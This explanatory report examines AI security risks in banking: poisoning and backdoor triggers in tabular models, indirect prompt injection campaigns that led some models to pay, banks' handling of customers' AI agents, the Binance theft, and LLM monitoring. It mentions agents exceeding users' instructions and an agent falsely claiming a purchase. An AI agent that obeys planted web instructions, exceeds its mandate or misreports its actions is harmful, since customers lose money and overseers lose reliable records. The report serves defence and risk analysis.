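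Gradual corruption of training data is hard to notice. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker added a few malicious records before each retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds and 0.73% after ten, but 30% after fifteen. A bank that compares each version of a model only with the previous one could miss the early damage, so it should also test new versions on a fixed set of cases with carefully checked labels.

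In federated learning, each bank trains a shared model on its own customers' data and sends only the resulting updates to a central server. This protects privacy, but the server cannot inspect the data behind the updates, so a compromised participant can submit harmful updates.

Poisoning can take effect sooner in tabular foundation models because they use labelled example rows each time they make a prediction. A false row can influence the next decision without retraining. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests this by adding copies of the target case with the wrong label. It also adds correctly labelled copies as a control, to separate the effect of the false label from that of repetition. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests a hidden trigger. The attacker gives some example rows an unusual value and labels them harmless, hoping that later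 malicious cases with the same value will pass. A bank that uses such a model should control who can add example rows and check the rows for duplicates with conflicting labels.

### Attack or ordinary drift?

Models also become less accurate when no one is attacking them. Customers spend differently in December, prices rise, and a factory closure can make previously reliable borrowers miss payments. This change is called drift. Zhang and colleagues' monitoring scheme lists drift separately from poisoning and model theft, although all three can change a model's results.

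Confirmed labels would help distinguish them, but they often arrive weeks late. A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until the next statement, and a loan can take months to default. If fraudsters make ten €700 payments a day and victims take six weeks to report them, the bank will have let through 420 payments worth €294,000 by the time the first reports arrive. Some labels never arrive, because a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

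The bank therefore needs signs that don't depend on labels. A cluster of payments just below a threshold is one of the earliest. If payments between €690 and €700 quadruple while those between €680 and €690 stay the same, general growth in spending is unlikely to be the cause. The bank should compare the same band with earlier weeks, because honest customers also like round amounts. It should also check whether the limit is public, since customers may deliberately stay below a limit they know about. The bank can also move the threshold. If the cluster moves to just below the new limit within days, someone is probably testing payments to find it.

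Near-duplicate applications can reveal probing before any money moves, especially if they come from one device. A broker or a large employer can also generate many similar applications, but those applicants should have separate bank histories and independently verifiable jobs.

Loans that default together provide stronger evidence of an attack, but only after the lender has lost money. In a recession, defaults tend to rise across many groups, including customers approved long before. An attack is more likely if the lender approved the defaulted loans in the same fortnight, the scores were just above the threshold, and the borrowers never made a payment. A local employer's collapse could produce a similar cluster, so the lender should check for a shared economic cause before accusing anyone.

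A search for unusual cases will miss some attacks. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies malware that must both pass as harmless and avoid being among the samples, typically the 500 most unusual, that a drift detector selects for an analyst. Fraudsters could likewise choose common amounts and typical applicant profiles. Each case would then look normal, so the bank should also look for groups of cases that are too similar.

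### Are honest customers who improve their score gaming it?

Many of the fields a fraudster might manipulate are also ones an honest borrower can improve. The six in the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues include income and the use of revolving credit. The researchers altered the records by computer, so their results don't reveal how real applicants behave. A change in one of these fields can have very different meanings:

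- A customer who pays off a credit card and keeps the balance low has probably become a safer borrower. The score is working as intended.
- A customer who pays off the card just before the lender checks it, then borrows the money again, has given a true figure that says little about future risk.
- A customer who invents a salary or moves the same money in a circle to imitate income is deceiving the lender.

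The first customer is not gaming the score, even if raising it was the only motive. The third is committing fraud. The second is harder to judge because the information is true, but the customer has chosen when the lender sees it.

One argument for calling the second case gaming is that it can harm other borrowers. If applicants who know the trick look safer than they are, the lender may raise prices or tighten its rules for everyone. The counterargument is that customers have no duty to apply on an unfavourable day, and the lender chose to rely on a single day's balance. The counterargument seems stronger as long as the customer answers truthfully. The lender can instead use an average balance over several months, which rewards lasting improvement and makes a temporary change less useful.

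An applicant who is refused credit, reduces a debt and applies again three months later may submit two nearly identical applications with one improved field. This resembles the probing that monitoring is meant to catch, but the lender may have recommended exactly this change. Before treating the second application as suspicious, the lender should check whether the debt really fell and whether the applicant was following its advice.

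## Can a bank tell a customer's AI agent from the customer or a thief?

Honest behaviour can also look like an attack when customers let software do their banking. A third-party agent is an AI agent from outside the firm that acts for a customer. Some customers give their agent their username and password, and it logs in through the same website or app they use. A bank could once assume that a correct password came from either the customer or a thief, but now it may come from an agent the customer has asked to pay a bill.

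Such agents spread quickly in 2026. Meta launched its Muse assistant in September, and *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) quotes company figures of 10 million US downloads within 40 days and an average purchase of more than $200. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also promote their chatbots as shopping tools. At the British retailer John Lewis, AI agents' share of searches rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year.

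### Unvetted agents at large US banks

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios in October that large US banks had detected third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and login details, although most banks' rules require people to log in themselves. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter explains that in many cases the bank has had no chance to vet the agent.

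Some agents also contacted call centres or took steps that seemed to go beyond their users' instructions. Both behaviours are hard to interpret. A synthetic voice on the phone used to be a strong sign of fraud, but it could now belong to an agent calling for a real customer. The bank also can't see what the customer told the agent. If the instruction was "keep my savings wherever they earn the most", a transfer that looks unprompted to the bank may be what the customer wanted.

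The Axios article relies on unnamed sources and gives no figures for agents, accounts or losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the article, since an agent that logs in with its owner's permission breaks the bank's terms but may not be rogue. However, Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so a bank could have rogue agents on its platform without recognising them.

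The table shows how five banks had responded by late October, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Mills, Albu, 2026) and *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026).

| Bank | Position on third-party agents |
|---|---|
| Citi | Forbids them to log in or make transactions, but lets customers grant read-only access through certain data-sharing providers |
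| Bank of America | Limits their access to deposits until it has settled who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them until its own protective tools are ready |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun to block them |
| Wells Fargo | Restricts or blocks them according to Daly, though Mills reports only that it is trying to contain the risks |

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four big banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

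A month earlier, six banks from five countries had published principles for agentic commerce, meaning purchases by AI agents. They were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. According to The Express Tribune, they found customers enthusiastic but warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers feared that agents might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose money to scams, and didn't know who would help them. The banks also objected to agents that ask for card details and enter them directly into websites, or that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

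The six banks want disclosure when an agent is involved in a transaction. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment. A bank could use this record to check whether the payment matched the request.

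### Four explanations for one payment

Suppose a customer owes a plumber €480. The bank's log shows a correct password, a new payee and a payment of €480. At least four different things could have happened:

1. The customer asked an agent to pay the plumber, and it did.
2. The customer asked an agent to pay the plumber, but it paid another business with a similar name.
3. The customer asked an agent to pay the plumber, but hidden instructions in an invoice or web page redirected it to a criminal's account.
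4. A thief's agent logged in with a stolen password and paid an account that the thief controls.

The bank should leave a correct payment alone. It may be able to recover a mistaken payment from an honest recipient. If hostile content redirected the agent, changing the customer's password won't help, because the agent could read the same content again. If someone stole the password, the bank should lock the account at once, but locking the account of a customer whose agent paid correctly would cut them off from their own money.

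Criminals have already tried to redirect agents by hiding instructions in web pages, a technique that also works against a bank's own assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes two such campaigns. In one, criminals set up a fake documentation website for a programming library. They used text that human visitors couldn't see to tell AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. They repeated this in the page's structured data, which search engines use to interpret a page and agents may trust more than ordinary text.

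Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, with no real money at risk. It tested the agent on the site with 26 different models, and four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are well behind today's best models. The researchers had set no spending limit, but a limit might not have stopped the payment, since few people would set one below $3. Requiring the customer to approve each new payee would have given the customer a chance to stop the payment.

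The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present its fake site to models as the official one. No model accepted the fake when the researchers also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. The test measured only whether models accepted the site as official, but an agent that accepts a fake bank website might then enter the customer's password there. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the agent a list of verified bank addresses.

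Neither campaign targeted bank accounts, and Zscaler identifies no real agent that paid. The criminals' cryptocurrency address had received money, but the amounts were larger than the $3 licence fee and may have come from earlier scams. The fake documentation site also offered the licence to human visitors, so even a $3 payment could have come from a person.

### What timing and devices reveal

A bank can look for signs of software in a session's timing and errors. People pause to read, mistype and open the wrong page, while a program may complete a form in a fraction of a second. But an agent can add pauses, and people with password managers also fill in forms instantly. Even a perfect test for software would not separate a customer's agent from a thief's. Emerging Payments Association Asia's *Asia Pacific's Payments Industry Moves to Write Global Rulebook* (2026) warns that fraud systems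 built around human behaviour could wrongly flag legitimate agents on a large scale.

Device and network data can also give the bank some evidence. An agent that runs on its developer's servers may connect from a data centre, through a browser never used to log in to the account. The bank could learn which IP addresses a popular agent uses, but a thief could subscribe to the same service and connect from the same addresses.

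An agent on the customer's own phone is even harder to recognise. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports on a conference panel about software that looks like the customer to the bank because it uses the customer's phone, internet address and login. One speaker, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems would be able to tell their activity from his.

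Few measurements exist of how accurately banks can tell these agents apart. The closest substitute is a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and UK. According to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, 52% of banks said they could not distinguish good agents from bad ones, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. The survey asked for managers' opinions and did not test their systems, so some of the other 48% may be overconfident. Darwinium sells fraud detection, so it benefits if banks doubt their own.

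### Signed identities and mandates

Banks can instead require agents to identify themselves. A digital signature makes this possible:

1. The agent's developer creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and registers the other with the bank or a payment network.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request.
3. The bank checks the signature with the registered key. If it matches, the request came from someone with the secret key, and nobody has altered it on the way.

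A signature identifies the agent but not the person giving it orders. A thief with a stolen password might link the victim's bank account to a registered agent, whose signature would still be valid. The signature also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as it did last month. In Daly's article, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, recommends that companies reassess their controls when they change an agent's model, prompt, tools or mandate. But a bank may not know when an outside developer makes such a change, and the signature can stay the same.

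The bank therefore also needs to know what the customer authorised. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the panel that banks must confirm that the right person is involved, the right agent is acting for that person, the agent has permission to act, and the customer meant it to take this action. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he calls for human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

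For example, the customer could use the bank's app to sign a mandate for one payment of up to €480 to the plumber's account by Friday. The bank would then reject a payment to any other account, even if it didn't know why the agent had attempted it. But if the agent copied the account number from a forged invoice, the customer might sign the mandate without noticing. A broader mandate, such as "buy me a flight for under €300", doesn't name the seller, so a payment to a fake airline would satisfy it.

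The table compares the checks for the plumber's bill, assuming that the mandate contains the right account number and that the thief has the customer's password but not their phone.

| Check | Agent pays correctly | Agent makes a mistake | Hidden text redirects the agent | Thief's agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Behavioural timing | May look automated | May look automated | May look automated | May look automated |
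| Registered agent's signature | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the thief uses a registered agent |
| Customer's signed mandate | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A mandate depends on the bank knowing who signed it, but digital identity schemes vary widely between countries. Daly points to established schemes in Sweden, Norway and Singapore. EU states must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks must accept it by 2027, but the European Commission doubts that every country will meet the deadlines. In the US, the federal government has left digital identity to the states, some of which offer driving licences that people can store on a phone.

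### Registers of approved agents

Payment networks are building ways to recognise agents when they buy things. Mastercard says its Agent Pay scheme, launched in the US and Australia and piloted elsewhere, recognises and authenticates agents. Early Australian partners in Visa's Agentic Ready programme include ANZ, NAB and ING. ING was also one of the six banks that issued the September warning, so the warning does not amount to opposition to agent payments.

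These schemes use different methods. *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce*, by the payments technology company IXOPAY, counts about half a dozen emerging protocols (sets of technical rules). A merchant that supports one may lose visibility into transactions that arrive through another. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), it should help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents while keeping their own risk controls.

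Many of the protocols were still immature in early 2026. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, describes the Agent Payments Protocol as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain project Tempo, was already in live use and the most mature of those the survey examined. Still, Emerging Payments Association Asia reports that Alipay's AI Pay handled more than 120 million autonomous transactions in one week in February.

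A register of agents that make card purchases doesn't help a bank identify an agent that logs in to its website with a customer's password and makes a transfer, because no card network is involved. The bank itself would need to recognise the agent or offer it a separate way to access the account.

### Read-only access instead of a shared password

Banks already offer budgeting apps such as Quicken a separate way to access customers' accounts. The customer logs in with the bank and chooses what to share, and the bank gives the app a digital pass to read that information. The app doesn't need the customer's password, and the customer can cancel the pass without changing the password. Mills reports that most banks either allow AI agents this kind of access or are moving towards it.

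An agent cannot use a read-only pass to move money, whether by mistake or because of hidden instructions. It can still leak the customer's balance and transactions, which would help a criminal pose as the bank. The pass offers little protection if the customer also gives the agent a password, perhaps so it can pay bills.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is moving to lift a ban on banks charging third parties for access to customer data (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees*, 2026). High fees would give developers a reason to keep asking for passwords instead. Experts expect either banks or financial technology firms to sue, depending on how the fees work (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

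### Should banks block outside agents?

Banks mainly cite security and liability to justify their restrictions. Albu, summarising *Financial Times* reporting, says JPMorgan fears rogue agents that could number in the thousands. Bank of America wants to avoid cases where an agent moves money and the customer can't trace it. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Shikiar also told Daly that limiting or blocking agents is right while they lack verifiable credentials, though his organisation develops standards for such credentials.

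Agent developers and supporters of open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies, stress customer choice and competition. An agent can compare savings rates every day, which few people do, and banks have a lot to lose if it acts on the results. In a report that Albu cites, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, or $10 a year on $10,000, compared with at least $330 in those accounts.

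JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. The economist also warned that a loss of cheap deposits could affect lending and the wider financial system.

The banks therefore have a commercial reason to keep agents out, but their security concerns may still be valid. They have good reason to refuse shared passwords, because a password gives an agent far more power than most tasks require and makes its actions hard to distinguish from a thief's. The case for refusing every payment by an agent is weaker if the bank can verify both the agent and the customer's mandate. How a bank treats an agent's transfer to the customer's own savings account elsewhere would be a good test of the bank's motives, provided the bank can confirm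 that the customer opened the account, rather than a thief using the customer's name.

Read-only access preserves some competition, since an agent can find a better rate and leave the customer to move the money. But many customers won't get round to moving it, which is one reason to use an agent.

A bank can choose something between blocking agents and giving them complete freedom. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from agents that only give advice to agents that manage money without approval for each transaction. At the second level, an agent can make pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and a person approves exceptions. Ward says companies' treasury software already works much like this, with limited authority and a log of its actions. The broker Robinhood gives agents a separate account with spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off.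 A customer who puts $200 in such an account can lose no more than $200, provided the agent can't borrow.

Firms can also lose revenue by blocking agents. In Darwinium's survey, 48% of respondents allowed legitimate agents by default and 31% blocked them unless explicitly allowed. Organisations that blocked legitimate bots estimated that they lost an average of $3 million in revenue a year. Customers may also move to firms that accept agents. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards*, notes that financial technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead when the large banks called for standards.

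### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Whether US rules protect a customer when an AI agent transfers money from their bank account may depend on how the agent got the password. The rules generally protect consumers against transfers they didn't authorise, but a transfer does not normally count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it and has not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If courts treat agents the same way, a customer who shares a password could have to pay for the agent's mistakes, while a customer whose password was stolen would have much stronger protection.

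An agent redirected by hidden text is harder to classify, because the customer authorised the agent but a criminal chose the payee. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

Contracts can settle in advance who is liable for losses, often in the company's favour. According to American Banker, Robinhood's terms make the user responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". For card purchases, IXOPAY argues that losses fall on merchants by default, because card issuers aren't confident enough of an agent's identity and authority to share the risk. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability for such purchases in the UK as unresolved.

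In the UK, when a fraudster tricks a customer into making a bank transfer, the sending and receiving firms split the cost of reimbursement equally. Lawmakers could extend this model to agents. Legal analysis cited by Emerging Payments Association Asia suggests that a similar rule for agents could cause significant losses for payment firms because agents can authorise many payments quickly. The rule would also need to distinguish between an agent that a criminal deceived and one that paid the wrong recipient by mistake.

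Industry opinion is divided on who should be liable if an agent's purchase or account action goes wrong. In a Darwinium survey, 39% of respondents chose the AI company, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant or platform, and 11% the bank or payment processor. Another 15% wanted to share liability according to the circumstances. The respondents work for firms that could end up paying, so it is unsurprising that more of them chose the AI company than any other option.

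An AI agent can fail a customer without making any payment for a bank to refund. Chana Schoenberger, American Banker's editor-in-chief, asked the panel who would be at fault if an agent falsely claimed to have bought a plane ticket and the traveller found out at the airport. If no payment took place, the traveller would have missed the trip but had no payment to recover, and any claim would probably be against the agent's developer.

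Experts also disagree about whether the law needs to change. The International Monetary Fund, as quoted by Emerging Payments Association Asia, notes that current liability regimes "assume human intent and direct causation". GLEIF (2026), which oversees a global system of identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can allocate responsibility but that firms lack practical ways to prove what authority an agent had. Signed mandates could supply some of that proof. If the plumber's mandate named the right account and the bank paid another one, the bank would struggle to blame the customer. If the customer had signed a mandate naming the criminal's account, the record would show that the bank followed the instruction, but not whether the customer, the agent's developer or the bank should bear the loss.

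## How often do these attacks happen, and what have they cost?

How much these liability rules matter depends on how often criminals attack AI systems and how much they steal. There are four kinds of public evidence, and press coverage often confuses them.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The attack can work | Researchers' tiny transfers at Bunq and an unnamed business bank |
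| Attempt | Someone has set a trap | Hidden payment instructions on web pages, including the two campaigns Zscaler found |
| Confirmed incident | The attack worked on real victims | The Instagram takeovers |
| Confirmed loss | The attack cost a known amount | The Binance theft, in which an AI tool was one step |

Demonstrations are plentiful, but confirmed losses are scarce.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

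Indirect prompt injection is one of the easier attacks to look for from outside, because the attacker has to leave text where an AI agent will read it. Google searched for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The Gemini model then classified each text by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

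Most of the pages found by a simple phrase search were harmless, and many were research papers or security articles explaining prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, requests for AI agents to stay away, and requests for a better summary. One site tried to lure agents to a page of text that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others were instructions to delete the user's files, but they were crude and mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners.

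Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also didn't give the share of injections that were malicious.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, breaks its detections down by aim. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. Data destruction accounted for 14.2%, and attempts to get past AI content moderation for 9.5%. The article does not give the total behind these percentages. The sample may have been small, since six, three and two cases out of 21 would produce the same figures to within a tenth of a percentage point, but larger totals would fit too.

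In four of the 12 cases that Unit 42 describes, attackers tried to make an agent spend money. They wanted a paid subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

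A scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. This is the case most like a financial firm's problem, because a fraudulent claimant might similarly try to make an insurer's model approve a claim. Unit 42 describes web injection as "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad checker.

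Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports a similar search by the security company Forcepoint, using four stock phrases. Two of the ten pages were attempts to get money. One of them is the $5,000 PayPal page that Unit 42 also found, so adding the two lists would count it twice. Sewani argues that the exact amount and step-by-step instructions make it ready to use in an attack, but reports no payment.

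Several of Forcepoint's other finds look more like jokes or games. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is a request to repeat the word "cows". A third is an instruction to AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", which players look for in many hacking competitions. A fourth is in a comment labelled "AI funnies", a label Sewani interprets as a disguise. Sewani also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools, whereas Google saw mostly individuals. The shared wording is weak evidence of organisation, because people copying the same phrase from a blog post would produce the same pattern.

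Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against these attacks. Google, whose assessment is less alarming, also has an interest because it wants people to trust AI agents.

For a bank, the bigger problem is that all three searched the web, which doesn't cover payment references, emailed invoices or uploaded payslips. The searches also depend heavily on stock phrases, and the text that got past Bunq's guardrails contained none. They could therefore miss the attempts a bank most needs to know about. They could also exaggerate the danger of what they find, because a poisoned page does no financial harm until an agent that can spend money reads it and follows its instructions.

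### What incident databases count

An incident database should come closer to measuring harm, but much depends on what it accepts as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. AI writes the summaries and the reasons for including each case. Four entries on finance show how varied the cases are:

- OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* covers the Zscaler campaigns. The entry treats the harm as real and mentions financial losses, although Zscaler identified no real agent that paid.
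- OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) concerns Coinkite, a Canadian company that used AI to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The review missed a flaw that thieves later exploited, but the thieves did not attack the AI.
- OECD's *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (2026) concerns attackers who used AI to find weaknesses in a bitcoin exchange service. Customers' money stayed safe.
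- OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) covers a product launch. It is in the monitor because agents that trade on their own might cause losses later.

Counted together as "AI incidents in finance", these four cases total more than $100 million in losses, but none is a confirmed theft through an attack on a firm's AI.

The monitor also misses cases because it works from news articles. Suppose a forged invoice leads a bank's AI assistant to pay €900 to a criminal, and the bank refunds the customer. The bank has no reason to announce the loss and may record it as ordinary invoice fraud. A list of incidents also cannot provide a rate, because that would require knowing how many AI systems were in use and how many attacks failed.

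### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.
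2. In September, someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
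4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then moved on to others, including bitcoin.

The final cost is uncertain. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance put the amount frozen at about $3 billion and promised to cover all losses. By 3 November the figure for frozen or intercepted assets was $2.85 billion, which left about $3.45 billion out of reach. The eventual loss could be higher, because freezing assets doesn't return them. Binance replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds, according to Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026).

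Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service attribute the theft to a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The other steps used familiar methods such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and stolen credentials, and Segal says "None of it required a model." He calls the theft the first large case to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Cybore makes software that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so it benefits from attention to a theft that involved a fake video interview.

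Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, instead blames employees' "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI. This has some basis, since Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the June malware came with what the engineer thought was a popular AI coding tool. But a fake installer for any other popular program could have delivered the same malware, and the September infection came from a job interview.

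Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques. That phrase could mean that the attackers fed the tool deceptive text (manipulation), altered the tool itself, or used it with a legitimate engineer's access (misuse). Constantin's account doesn't establish which happened, or whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' computers without the tool.

Counting the whole theft as an attack on AI adds $6.3 billion to the loss figures, even though that attack was only one of at least four steps in the campaign. Leaving it out omits by far the largest case. It seems most accurate to list it separately, as a theft in which the firm's AI helped the attackers to an unknown extent.

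The case also shows why averages can mislead. Binance reports stopping 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but a single successful campaign cost more than most firms will ever lose to fraud. A firm that has blocked every attack so far can't use its own record to estimate how much the next one might cost.

### What the big fraud forecasts measure

Articles about AI and financial crime often cite a forecast that US fraud losses will reach $40 billion by 2027. The Center for Financial Services at the consulting firm Deloitte published the forecast in 2024, starting from losses of $12.3 billion in 2023. That starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded for the same year, which covers all online crime, whether or not the criminals used AI.

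The $40 billion is therefore a projection of how large fraud could become as criminals adopt generative AI. It doesn't measure attacks on banks' models, and it could come true without any. Such a forecast covers cases like the executive's cloned voice in the United Arab Emirates and the fake video call in Hong Kong, where AI helped criminals deceive people.

A count of fraud that uses AI would also leave out some attacks on AI. The Instagram hackers, for example, needed no AI of their own.

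### Few attacks, or few records of them?

This evidence could mean that the threat is still mostly potential. Google found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. Criminals also have easier options, such as posing as a recruiter or a bank's security team, which require no knowledge of how a model processes a payment reference. Very large losses are also hard to hide. Binance, for example, made a public statement the day after the theft.

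Alternatively, firms may be missing attacks because they don't record them as attacks. Meta took about six weeks to discover the Instagram takeovers. At Binance, nine days passed between the use of the AI tool and the theft. When an attacker fools a scoring model, the log shows an ordinary approval, and a customer whose AI agent paid the wrong account may report only an unfamiliar payment.

Employees may also have reasons not to report an attack. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's coding test on a work laptop can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the same incentive exists at any firm. He recommends that firms promise in advance not to punish employees who report such mistakes.

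How much the lack of public cases proves depends on how likely a case is to become public. If each successful attack independently has probability q of being recognised and published, the chance that n attacks leave no public trace is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack has a 5% chance of being publicly reported (q = 5%), there is a 36% chance that none of 20 attacks is reported, but less than a 1% chance that none of 100 is. If q is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 attacks is reported. For a theft of billions, q is close to 1, so the scarcity of public cases is good evidence that such thefts are rare. But q may be tiny for a €900 payment that the bank quietly refunds, so a lack of public cases is very weak evidence that such fraud is rare.

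The evidence is also ageing. Google's latest scan used data from February 2026, seven months before Meta launched Muse. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now automate more of the work.

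## What should monitoring record?

Firms can't count attacks they never recorded. A bank needs more than ordinary access logs to stop an attack before money leaves and to work out afterwards what happened.

A bank may need only a few fields to stop an attack, such as the age of the email address that received a reset link, but it needs the exact text that reached the model to reconstruct one. It can't reconstruct the attack by asking the same question again, because the customer's records will have changed and the supplier may have updated the model. Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently.

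### From attack routes to evidence

The monitoring scheme by Zhang and colleagues borrows from endpoint detection and response, in which security teams continuously watch a company's computers and follow set procedures when something goes wrong. The researchers argue that firms should expect some attacks on language models to succeed. Tests before launch cover only the attacks testers thought of, and guardrails can miss an attack spread over several steps.

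The scheme divides a request into eight stages: (1) the user's message, (2) the lookup of available tools, (3) the combined prompt with any retrieved text, (4) the model's draft or plan, (5) the tool results, (6) the final prompt, (7) the final response and (8) its delivery.

Where hostile text leaves traces depends on the stage at which it enters. An instruction typed by the customer appears at stage 1, while one hidden in a payment reference first appears at stage 3 or 5, depending on how the software fetches the record. An instruction can also enter at stage 2, in the description of an outside supplier's tool. A bank that saves only the visible conversation has records of only stages 1 and 8, so it might see that the assistant gave a strange answer but be unable to find out who caused it.

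Zhang and colleagues link 14 categories of threat to the evidence each one leaves. The table gives a selection of that evidence.

| Threat | What happens | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text acts as an instruction | Messages, retrieved text and tool results, with their sources |
| Adversarial inputs | Disguised text or files get past filters | Counts of invisible characters, text extracted from images |
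| Response manipulation | Answers drift over many turns | A safety score for each turn, changes to the assistant's memory |
| Denial of service or runaway cost | Requests use up money or capacity | Tokens, tool calls and cost per request |
| Live data poisoning | False feedback or documents mislead a system that learns in use | The origin and timing of each item |
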